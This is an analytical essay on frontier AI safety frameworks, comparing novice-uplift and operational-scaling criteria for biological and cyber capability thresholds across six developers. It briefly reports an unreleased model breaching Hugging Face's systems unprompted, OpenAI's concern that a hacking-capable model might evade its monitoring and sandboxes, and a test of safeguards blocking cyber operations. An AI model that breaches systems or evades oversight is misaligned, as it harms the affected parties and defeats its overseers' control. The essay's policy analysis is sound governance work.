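# Novice uplift and operational scaling as criteria for frontier AI capability thresholds

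## Capability thresholds, uplift and what the frameworks now count

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, defined in advance, at which a model's developer commits to assess the model further or apply safeguards. Safeguards are measures against misuse or theft of the model, such as refusals of harmful requests, monitoring, restricted access and security controls. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, set these thresholds for a few dangers, mainly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the behaviour of AI systems that act on their own.

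Developers have used two different criteria to set capability thresholds for misuse by people. Under a novice-uplift criterion, a model crosses the threshold when people with little or basic training can use it to do what previously required an expert. Under an operational-scaling criterion, it crosses when it removes a limit on the number, speed or cost of harmful operations, whoever runs them. The criteria give different results when a model makes skilled attackers much faster but gives beginners little help, or the reverse. A developer can also try to avoid choosing between them by estimating expected harm directly, multiplying each possible event's probability by its damage and adding the results.

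### From threat model to safeguards

Developers write their thresholds into frontier safety frameworks, public documents that set out how a company intends to find and manage the most severe risks from its models. The first appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. More than a dozen firms followed after signing safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include all six companies compared later in this section, so its reports are the industry's own account of its practices. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since built on the frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance institute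 GovAI. OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European requirements.

The frameworks deliberately cover a narrow set of risks. According to the Forum, a risk belongs in them if the model adds something existing tools do not, the harm could affect many people or reach tens of billions of dollars, there is a credible path to that harm, and it could happen too fast or be too permanent for anyone to respond afterwards. Some cybercrimes fit these criteria better than others. A single attack on a power grid might qualify, while fraud and extortion may cause losses that large only across many small incidents.

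The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares compute, risk, outcome and capability thresholds. A compute threshold, set by the amount of computation spent on training, is easy to check but a poor guide to danger, because a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. A risk threshold states an acceptable probability and size of harm, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic failures per flight hour. It is the most directly tied to harm, but aviation regulators have decades of failure data and AI developers have very little. An outcome threshold starts from a scenario the developer wants to prevent, and testers then check whether the model would uniquely enable it. Most developers settled on capability thresholds, which the Forum called a compromise because they are closer to harm than compute thresholds and easier to measure than risk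 thresholds. Capability is therefore a proxy for harm, and the dispute between novice uplift and operational scaling is largely about which is the less misleading proxy.

Before any testing, a developer builds a threat model, an account of who might attack, what steps they would take, and where attackers now get stuck. The developer uses these bottlenecks to decide what to test. For cyberattacks, the tests include capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, often without defenders. Some researchers also run controlled trials that compare people who have the model with people who have only a search engine. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to decide on the accumulated evidence, because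 a single test is seldom conclusive, and acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of results is enough. Developers therefore have to use judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Frameworks differ in what they require once a model reaches a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends the level and type of safeguards. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. A model that reaches the Critical level also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

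A threshold can affect a company's conduct before anyone has established that a model crossed it, as happened with OpenAI's Astra. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. The company changed several safety practices while the question was still open, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 1, after further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold. It said that, with suitable tools and access, Astra could discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step.

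A capability threshold concerns what the least restricted version of a model can do, whereas the risk to the public depends on what gets past the safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten multistage cyber operations under each of three sets of safeguards. The safeguards for ordinary users blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Those for verified defenders blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Those for authorised attack-testing teams blocked none, and the model completed 34. The test was small, with only ten operations, and it does not show how often a determined attacker could trick the model into complying through an ordinary account.

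### Uplift, and compared with what

Uplift is the difference a model makes to what an actor can achieve, compared with the counterfactual baseline of tools and knowledge the actor would have without it.

Suppose that one in ten beginners can replace a kitchen tap with no guidance, seven in ten can with a free video, and eight in ten can with an AI assistant. The assistant's uplift is one extra success in ten compared with the video, but seven compared with no guidance, even though the assistant is the same in both comparisons. A professional plumber could fit the tap without the assistant, but might use it for quotes and paperwork and so fit six taps a day instead of four. This is also uplift, but a study that measures only whether people succeed would not detect it.

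In dangerous fields, the choice of baseline can decide whether a model crosses a threshold, and developers have chosen different baselines. Some use a fixed date, as OpenAI's biological threshold does by comparing models with the tools of 2021, in the wording reproduced in the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that Anthropic used a 2023 baseline for its initial assessments. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons still involves a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Other developers compare a new model with whatever exists at the time. In the Forum's survey, Microsoft included currently available open-weights models (which anyone can download and run) in the baseline, and Meta included other companies' frontier models.

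With a moving baseline, each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so several models can together add a lot of risk even though each adds too little to cross a threshold. The Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline prevents it, but a careful developer may then hold back a model whose equivalent is already on sale elsewhere.

Developers also consider their rivals when deciding how strict their safeguards must be. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements if another company has released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. It must then confirm that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) commits the company to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms,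 even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. The company must also seek its board's explicit approval when an argument based on that comparison plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

### Three changes a model can make

The tap example contains two different effects, and a third is possible. A model can let more people do a thing. It can let the same people do more of it. Or it can make possible something that nobody could do before. In cyber terms, a teenager with no training produces working ransomware; an established gang attacks more companies each month with the same staff; or someone finds a way into a class of system that had resisted every attacker. One model might do all of these at once, in different proportions, which is why it helps to have a single expression in which each effect has its place:

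**harm per year = the sum over skill groups of (willing actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success)**

A skill group might be novices, competent criminals, or the hacking units of states. Willing actors are the people or teams in that group who are prepared to try. Attempts per actor depend on how much time, money and staff each has. The chance of success depends on both the actor's skill and the target's defences, and damage per success is an average. A model's effect on harm is this sum with the model minus the sum with the baseline tools.

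Under the novice-uplift criterion, a developer tracks the chance of success in the low-skill groups. The number of willing actors in those groups may also grow, because people who expect to fail seldom try. Under the operational-scaling criterion, the developer tracks attempts per actor in every group. If a model makes something new possible, the chance of success against some target rises from zero, and the damage per success may rise too. A developer who judges by expected harm needs to account for all of these factors across every group.

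Productivity-only uplift, a gain in speed, volume or cost for actors who could already do the task, raises attempts per actor and leaves the other terms unchanged. Because the terms multiply, the same gain adds the most harm in groups that already succeed often and do great damage when they succeed, and very little in groups that nearly always fail.

The expression is a way to tally harm, and it leaves things out. Its terms affect one another. More attempts can lower the chance of success, because defenders who see the same attack many times learn to stop it, and defenders have AI models of their own. An average damage figure can hide a rare catastrophe. The sum also counts only harm that someone intends. Axios described an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with no malicious user whose skill or attempts could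 be counted.

### What the six companies' cyber thresholds name

The table below builds on one the Forum published in February 2026, which records each company's wording as of January 2026. Each of the last four columns shows whether a particular feature appears in the wording itself. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. A hardened target is a system that its owners have patched, monitored and configured to current good practice.

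| Company and date of wording | Threshold in brief | Actor's skill | Scale or cost | Autonomy | Target hardness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, January 2026 | Actor can find new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation | Yes: moderately skilled | No | In part | No |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No cyber threshold | – | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | Uplift with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm at severe scale | No | Size of harm only | No | No |
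| Meta, January 2026 | Compromise of a corporate network; exploitation of critical zero-days before a fix; mass fraud | No | Yes, for fraud | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft, January 2026 | Four levels, from basic information to attacks on hardened targets | Yes: low-skilled to expert | No | In part | Critical level only |
| OpenAI, January 2026 | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling; Critical: new exploits or attack strategies against hardened systems | No | Yes, at High | Yes | Yes |

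The Anthropic row differs from the Forum's because Anthropic has since changed its policy. In January the Forum still listed an Anthropic entry about significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. On February 24, eleven days after the Forum's report came out, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in a position to carry out sabotage, and one for automated research. None covers cyberattacks, and Anthropic had not added one that does by version 3.4 in July. The company now limits the policy to catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and handles other concerns through its usage rules.

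Anthropic still restricts cyber use. The blocked attempts described earlier come from a scheme that, according to Help Net Security, gives verified professionals three tiers of access, with the fewest blocks for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank payment networks. But Anthropic's policy no longer states in advance a cyber capability level at which such restrictions must begin. A company can have strict safeguards without such a threshold, but outsiders then have fewer stated commitments to hold it to.

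OpenAI's row may change soon, because Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The existing levels were still in use in November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical that month, up from High for its predecessor, and released it to a small group of vetted customers.

The Frontier Model Forum concluded from its members' frameworks, and from discussions among their experts, that cyber thresholds centre on two capabilities. It calls them "non-expert uplift", where a model significantly helps people with limited expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and "autonomous cyberattack", where a system executes an attack from end to end without human intervention. Part of the Forum's reasoning about autonomous attacks is that human operators are few and get tired,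 whereas an autonomous system could work continuously against many targets at once.

The table supports only part of this account. Full or partial automation appears in the wording of four of the five companies with a cyber threshold in the table. Two, Amazon and Microsoft, mention the actor's skill. The Forum writes that almost all current thresholds focus on closing the gap between people with limited training and specialists, but the wording used by Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI would apply equally to experts and beginners. These companies may have novices in mind when they apply their thresholds, even though they did not write this down. Based on the published text, there seems to be less agreement about non-expert uplift than the Forum suggests.

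Autonomy is also different from scale. A system that completes an attack unaided frees its operator's time, but the operator can make more attempts only if running the system costs less than the labour it replaces. A model could also increase scale without autonomy by removing a bottleneck, for example by writing exploits quickly for a human team that still directs every operation. OpenAI explicitly includes scaling in its High threshold, and Meta mentions it for fraud. For the other entries in the table, a developer would have to infer scaling from automation.

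Several key terms in the thresholds have no agreed meaning. Developers qualify uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum acknowledges that each company must judge for itself how much that is. The security "best practice" that defines a well-protected target has no agreed meaning either. Two companies could therefore apply nearly identically worded thresholds to equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

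The Forum also found that the frameworks generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, known as advanced persistent threats. It suggests this may be because such groups gain less from the tools at first or pay more attention to international norms, but it grants that they may be able to do the greatest harm. Microsoft is an exception, since its Critical level includes helping an expert actor develop novel strategies against hardened targets. Wordings that name no actor, such as OpenAI's, would also cover experts in principle.

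Under the harm formula, leaving experts out is safe only if a model changes little for them or if they are too few to matter. Their chance of success and damage per success are already high, so a modest rise in their attempts could outweigh a large improvement among novices who still mostly fail. The Forum leaves open the related question of whether to judge uplift by its effect on one actor attempting a large attack or by its cumulative effect across a population of novices, each of whom might do little damage alone.

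## The case for thresholds based on what novices can do

Developers agree on the novice-uplift criterion most fully in biology. All six companies in the table above had a biological threshold of this kind in May 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared them. The wording varied, but all six treated a model as dangerous if it greatly increased the ability of people with little scientific training to get, make or use a biological weapon, beyond what their other resources allowed.

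A month later, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected its models to become capable of "novice uplift" soon. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the High level.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic word the threshold

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model has High biological and chemical capability if it can give "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. Counterfactual assistance is uplift in the sense defined earlier, so a model that only repeats a textbook provides none. OpenAI does not quantify "meaningful".

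The baseline for uplift is a person with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. These include search engines, journals and textbooks but not ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Any help that chatbots have added since then counts as uplift, including help that anyone can now get free from an older model.

A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". This presumably includes a recent biology graduate but not someone who has not studied science since school. A model can therefore reach the High threshold even if it is of no use to most of the public.

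The word "known" limits the threshold to agents already recognised as weapons. OpenAI covers new ones at the Critical level, which a model reaches if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment. This follows the framework's general rule that High covers a significant increase in existing routes to severe harm, while Critical covers unprecedented routes. For novices and known agents, OpenAI's concern is that terrorist attacks by non-state groups become more likely and more frequent.

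"Enables" is harder to define. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is unclear what capability the High threshold is about. The word could mean that a novice with the model can finish a working weapon or, more loosely, that the model helps with the steps where novices usually fail. OpenAI's tests fit the looser reading better, because they don't require anyone to make anything. They measure whether a model gives useful information at five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and whether it can do practical tasks such as ordering materials online.

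Anthropic's threshold began as part of a wider one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model crossed that wider threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The company described the comparison in more detail than OpenAI does. It considered an attacker with funding, up to a year and no initial specialised expertise, and compared what that person could do with full access to the model with what they could do using the online resources of 2023.

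In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for non-novel weapons (CB-1) still refers to a person with a basic technical background. It no longer includes radiological and nuclear weapons, and covers only chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". The threshold for novel weapons (CB-2) concerns help to stronger actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, and damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic revised CB-2 again in May 2026.

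CB-1 now requires Anthropic to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who report ways around the safeguards, and controls against theft of the model. At this level, Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

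### Why skill matters so much

The argument for these thresholds starts from the observation that mass harm requires both the ability and the wish to cause it. Few people know how to make a biological weapon, and very few of them want to. Many more people lack the knowledge, and some of them would use a weapon if they had one. Their lack of skill protects everyone else. If a widely available model supplies the missing skill, all of them gain it at once, and a single success could be a disaster. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

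Anthropic gave almost this reason for its 2025 threshold, writing that a model with this capability might put such harm within reach of far more people, and that there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. The argument depends on the second claim as well as the first, because a larger number of capable attackers would not mean more harm if better vaccines or earlier detection cancelled out the extra attempts.

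The harm formula from the previous section shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 experts could make a certain weapon and 10 million science graduates currently could not. In each group, one person in a million attempts it each year, so experts make one attempt per century and graduates make ten a year. Experts succeed half the time, and graduates without a model succeed once in 100,000 attempts.

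| Case | Successes per year, experts | Successes per year, graduates | Average gap between successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.005 | 0.0001 | About 196 years |
| Model raises graduates' success to 1 in 100 | 0.005 | 0.1 | About 10 years |
| Model raises graduates' success to 1 in 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.001 | About 167 years |
| Model doubles experts' attempts and does nothing else | 0.01 | 0.0001 | About 99 years |

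In the second row, 99 of every 100 graduates still fail, yet attacks become about twenty times as frequent. Supporters of the criterion are not much reassured that most novices would fail even with help, because there are so many potential novices that a low success rate is enough to produce attacks.

The other rows are less favourable to novice-based thresholds. If the model raises the graduates' success rate only to one in 10,000, it has made them ten times as effective but hardly changed the danger. Doubling the experts' attempts, which is productivity-only uplift, does more harm in this example. The case for watching novices depends on how much they improve and the success rate they reach, so a developer cannot settle it just by showing that novices do better with the model than without it.

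The example also assumes that graduates and experts are equally willing, which may be wrong in either direction. Experts often work in institutions where colleagues would notice odd behaviour, and they have careers to lose. But anyone determined enough might train for years to become an expert.

The number of people a model could help also affects the choice of safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves its security standard had to stop. It explained that the threat behind its novice threshold involves large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model. A rogue employee who kept a stolen copy would enable only a few people to cause harm, whereas one who published it could enable every willing novice. The exclusion therefore makes most sense if insiders are unlikely to leak the model widely.

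### Practical advantages

A developer can test novice uplift directly, with controlled trials that compare people with and without the model. The Frontier Model Forum considers such trials well suited to testing whether a model helps non-experts with laboratory problems, and notes that they do not need biosafety experts as participants. The trials measure the difference in performance between the two groups, which is closer to the danger than a model's score on exam questions. Their results have been mixed, and a later section examines them.

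In routine practice, though, developers rely on cheaper automated tests. OpenAI runs them on every model covered by its framework and describes them as proxies for the threshold. If the results are inconclusive, its Safety Advisory Group can ask for a closer study, such as laboratory work with human participants. The company may therefore decide whether a model has reached a novice threshold without observing any novices. It also treats any test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

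The other advantage is that a model does not cross the threshold merely by being useful. It can help a virologist plan experiments in half the time, or a drug company screen twice as many compounds, without making any novice dangerous. OpenAI says its biological category covers a model's ability both to accelerate research and to expand access to it, but the High threshold depends only on the help that novices receive. Almost every capable model speeds up its users' work. If that were enough to cross a biological threshold, the threshold would do little to help developers identify which models need special protection.

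Novice uplift and productivity partly overlap, however. The Frontier Model Forum's definition includes reductions in the expertise, resources or time that low-skilled actors need. A model that shortened a novice's project from five years to one could therefore count, even if the person would eventually have succeeded alone. Anthropic's one-year limit in 2025 had the same effect, since someone who needed five years without the model would have failed within a year. These definitions exclude faster work by people who were already experts.

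### Objections and replies

Companies define "novice" differently. The table below gives the novice part of each company's biological threshold as the Frontier Model Forum recorded it in May 2025, except that Anthropic's wording is from February 2026.

| Company | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon |
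| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | Make or obtain, and deploy, a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | Cause a mass-casualty event |
| Meta | Small cells of low or moderate skill | Succeed at complex chemical and biological laboratory work |
| Microsoft | High: a medium-skilled person, such as a science graduate; Critical: a low-skilled person | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat |
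| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |

Amazon's definition of a non-expert could include a physicist with a doctorate. Google DeepMind's describes an actor who lacks resources but may still be skilled. OpenAI's novice only has to create the threat, while Amazon's must also deploy it reliably. Two companies could therefore test the same model on different people, require them to achieve different things, and both accurately report that they had tested for novice uplift.

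A supporter can reply that the differences are manageable if each company says whom it counts as a novice. A graduate needs less help than a person with no training, so a model will normally become dangerous in a graduate's hands first. Companies that define a novice as someone with a relevant degree have therefore chosen the more cautious option. Microsoft rates helping someone with a known weapon as Medium if the person is already an expert, High if they are medium-skilled, and Critical if they are low-skilled. Such definitions answer the objection within one company, but they do not make results comparable across companies.

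A fixed baseline, by contrast, becomes less informative as it ages. By late 2026, a comparison with 2021 covers five years of progress, and older models may already give novices most of the uplift that a new model shows. Once one model has crossed the threshold, every successor of similar ability will cross it too, so crossing it is little evidence of what a particular release changes. It is also hard to find people who can act as though it were still 2021. Anthropic admitted that its comparison with 2023 was hard to make in practice.

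But Anthropic meant the baseline to measure how much risk the current generations of models create altogether, not the effect of a single release. A fixed year also prevents the risk creep described earlier, though the Frontier Model Forum doubts that it can remain suitable in the long run. This defense of the baseline seems right for a safeguard that should stay in force as long as the danger lasts, but it is weaker if anyone can already download an equally capable model.

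Critics also doubt that information is what novices lack. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that it is learned by practice and hard to put into words. A novice may know every step of a procedure and still ruin the samples. Novices also need equipment, dangerous materials and the patience to keep trying through months of failure. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that information alone may not be enough to overcome these obstacles. It therefore recommends using the novice threshold mainly to decide whether to do further risk assessment or add safeguards, and considering it together with other thresholds.

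OpenAI used similar reasoning when it moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of the categories it tracks most closely. It pointed out that building a working nuclear weapon requires extensive, classified expertise, as well as fissile material and specialised equipment. No chatbot can supply the fissile material. If biological weapons depended as heavily on scarce materials, a threshold based on skill would be misplaced for them too.

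Supporters reply that a model can help with practice as well as theory by suggesting what went wrong when an experiment fails, and OpenAI's tests cover this kind of troubleshooting. Developers can also test whether a model helps people acquire materials, which the Forum lists among the bottlenecks to examine. Amazon's threshold includes the word "reliably", and part of Meta's requires small cells to execute laboratory protocols "consistently". Both set a higher standard than answering questions correctly. Finally, as the invented figures showed, a low success rate can still be dangerous when many people might try. But this last argument holds only if the model raises the success rate well above its starting point. If nearly all novices still fail for lack of manual skill or materials, the model adds little danger. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence about people doing laboratory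 work.

Finally, a novice threshold leaves out the people best able to cause harm. Companies address this by adding thresholds for experts, as OpenAI does at its Critical level and Anthropic does with CB-2. The Frontier Model Forum found full agreement only on low-skilled actors, but several companies also wanted to know when a model helps people with doctoral-level training develop something new. The Forum gives the example of a trained biologist who uses a model to design gene-editing experiments more efficiently. It says this may cross a critical threshold if the biologist can then create a highly dangerous new pathogen more effectively.

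Most of the expert thresholds require novelty, so neither they nor the novice thresholds cover an expert team that uses a model to make a known weapon much faster. Microsoft covers this case at its Medium level. Anthropic covered part of it in 2025 with a threshold for state weapons programmes that included "substantially accelerating existing processes". Anthropic's policy of February 2026 replaced that threshold with wording about novel weapons and extreme damage that does not mention acceleration. A developer might defend the gap by saying that few experts can make known weapons and that those who can have seldom used them. But this defence depends on a judgement about the experts' willingness, which testing a model cannot confirm.

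### Whether the argument carries over to cyberattacks

Amazon and Microsoft also use skill to define cyber thresholds. Amazon's threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum recorded it in January 2026, applies when a model gives a "moderately skilled" person enough material help to find new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation. "Moderately skilled" means having roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations. Amazon sets a lower starting skill for biological weapons, where any non-expert qualifies.

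Microsoft again uses a series of levels. At Medium, a model helps a low-skilled person with simple attacks such as phishing, which means tricking people into giving up information or opening malicious files. At High, it gives someone of low to medium skill meaningful uplift in carrying out highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure. At Critical, it helps a low-skilled person find and exploit major flaws, or lets a well-resourced expert use novel strategies against hardened targets.

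The argument from scarce skill is weaker for cyberattacks. Criminal gangs and state hacking units already have both skill and motive, and they attack constantly. Attackers without the skill can rent tools from those who have it. In ransomware-as-a-service, developers rent out software that locks a victim's files and take a share of the ransom, so their customers do not need to know how to write it. If a model writes similar software for a beginner, the result should be compared with what the beginner could have rented. Amazon compares its model with "other publicly available research or tools", but it is unclear whether that includes tools on criminal markets.

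Another invented example shows how much the existing attackers matter. Suppose 1,000 skilled attackers each succeed 20 times a year, and a model lets 10,000 beginners each succeed once. Successful attacks rise by half, from 20,000 to 30,000, which is serious but far less than the twentyfold rise in the biological example. The new attackers would also tend to succeed against poorly defended victims, so the damage might rise by a smaller proportion than the number of attacks.

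A single cyberattack can be catastrophic, but beginners did not carry out the best-known ones. The Frontier Model Forum cites NotPetya and the Morris Worm as precedents for worst-case planning. NotPetya spread through companies around the world in 2017, and Western governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence. A graduate student in computer science wrote the Morris Worm, which disrupted much of the early internet in 1988. Two cases are weak evidence, and a model might change the pattern, but neither case gives a reason to assume that the worst attacks would come from newly capable novices.

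Cyber also differs from CBRN weapons in the scope for defence. A model that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner, who can then fix it. In a 2025 policy, Anthropic set no fixed cyber threshold and gave possible defensive use as an example of why strict safeguards might prove unnecessary. It saw no comparable reason to expect defence to keep up for CBRN weapons. The defensive benefit in cyber is still uncertain, however, because many organisations install fixes late or never.

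The novice criterion still makes sense for cyber work where skill remains scarce. Few people can find a serious zero-day in well-defended software or disrupt a power grid, and an amateur cannot easily hire someone who can. Zero-days are for sale, but most beginners could not afford the valuable ones. Amazon's requirement of new, high-value flaws and Microsoft's reference to critical infrastructure both concern such skills. By contrast, a model that helps a beginner write phishing messages replaces something that was already cheap.

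## The case for thresholds based on removing limits to scale

Some criminal gangs and state hacking units already have the skill to attack but are limited by time and money. Each target takes hours of human work, so they attack some victims and leave many others alone. Under the operational-scaling criterion, a model crosses the threshold if it removes these limits. Among the six companies compared earlier, OpenAI uses this criterion most explicitly, in its High threshold for cybersecurity.

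### OpenAI's High threshold, clause by clause

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI says a model could do this by automating operations from start to finish against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, which presumably means flaws that attackers could use in a real operation.

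Because this wording does not specify an actor, a model could reach High by helping a state agency, a ransomware gang or a student, so long as it removes a bottleneck. "Removes" sets a strict standard, since easing a bottleneck is not enough. "Existing" is less clear. Unlike the biological threshold, which compares the model with the tools of 2021, the cyber threshold has no baseline year, so it is uncertain whether a bottleneck still "exists" once a rival's model has removed it.

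OpenAI introduces the two kinds of automation with the word "including", which suggests that a model could also remove bottlenecks in other ways. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* interprets the threshold as requiring automation, and objects that models may "massively boost" human attackers before they automate anything. OpenAI could reply that its wording already covers this case. But the objection still applies in practice, because the company's tests, described below, concentrate on the two kinds of automation.

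OpenAI warns that removing bottlenecks could upset the balance between attackers and defenders by automating existing attacks and increasing their volume. Higher volume alone could have this effect because defenders have bottlenecks too. Suppose a security team can investigate 100 suspicious events a day and receives 90. If attackers double their activity, the team receives 180 and must ignore 80, even though the attacks are no more sophisticated. The effect would be smaller if the team also used AI to investigate faster, which is why OpenAI refers to a balance and not just to the number of attacks.

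OpenAI also justifies the threshold on the grounds that a model with strong hacking skills that can act alone for long periods might get around the company's own monitoring and sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it runs models. A High rating in cybersecurity therefore requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use, as well as security controls and protection against misuse. OpenAI's guidelines for a High rating in biology do not require the safeguards against misaligned behaviour.

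### A known harm at a new scale

OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it meets five conditions, which it says Meta's framework partly inspired. The risk must have a plausible path to harm, the relevant capability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Finally, the risk must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the outcome with existing tools, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost".

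With this last condition, OpenAI puts novice uplift and operational scaling on an equal footing. Ransomware in a single hospital is an old problem, but ransomware in every hospital in a country during the same week could be a net new one, even if the attackers were experienced and used familiar software. So could the same attack by a lone amateur, or for a hundredth of the usual price. OpenAI applies the test when it decides which dangers to track, not when it rates individual models, but it does not require a new type of attack before it treats a risk as new.

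The requirement for immediate or irremediable harm fits large-scale crime less well, because a wave of small thefts builds up over months and gives people time to respond. The same commentary argues that small-scale misuse would probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse, and that a company offering a model only through its own servers could then withdraw it. This argument is good when the crime wave is slow and the model is hosted. It is weaker if automated attacks spread within days, and it does not apply to models that have been stolen or that anyone can download.

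Meta also mentions scale in its cyber thresholds, but only for fraud. A scale threshold suits fraud because a single scam rarely ruins more than one household or firm, and almost all the damage comes from repetition. Under OpenAI's definition of severe harm, fraud would qualify on economic grounds alone only if losses reached hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI's Critical level concerns new pathways to harm. A model reaches it by finding and developing working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention. It also qualifies by devising and carrying out a novel attack strategy against hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI says that novel operations are usually the most serious because they are unpredictable and scarce, and that a single actor able to break into all software could cause a catastrophe. A model could therefore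 reach High by multiplying familiar attacks, but reaching Critical would require something unprecedented. The distinction is imperfect, since exploits for "many" systems also imply some scale.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) describes High differently from the framework. It defines a High model as one that can develop working zero-day exploits for use over a network against well-defended systems, or that can meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions into businesses or industrial sites. This description leaves out scaling, so it would not cover a model that let a gang run ten times as many ordinary ransomware attacks, although the framework would. It would cover a model that helped one state team with one very quiet intrusion, even if the model removed no bottleneck to scaling.

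The summary suggests that OpenAI sometimes thinks of High as a level of sophistication, though it probably did not signal a change of policy, because OpenAI returned to the framework's wording two months later. Scale was still part of the public discussion that month. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's models could work alone for longer, which made brute-force attacks possible, where an attacker succeeds by making a great many attempts.

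### Why cheaper attacks reach more victims

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two universities, make the most detailed economic case for watching scale in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025). They assume a capable criminal group that wants money and is short of funds and staff time. They argue that such a group must currently choose between putting great effort into one rich target, such as a bank, and running the same crude attack on millions of people. Tailoring an attack to each of a million victims would take far too much labour.

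They express the value of an attack to the criminal in a simple formula:

**value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit**

The cost of developing an exploit is mostly fixed, so attackers prefer software with many users. Carlini and colleagues point out that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with ten million, but not a thousand times less. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make an average of $1 per user. An exploit for the popular program costs $1 million and brings in $10 million. An exploit for the obscure program costs $20,000 and brings in only $10,000, so criminals would have no financial reason to develop it. If a model cut the cost by more than half, the obscure program and thousands like it would become worth attacking.

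A modest saving can therefore have a large effect. Criminals can attack their usual victims faster, and they can also attack people who had been safe only because they were not worth the trouble. These people may be badly prepared, since small programs tend to have weaker protection than popular ones.

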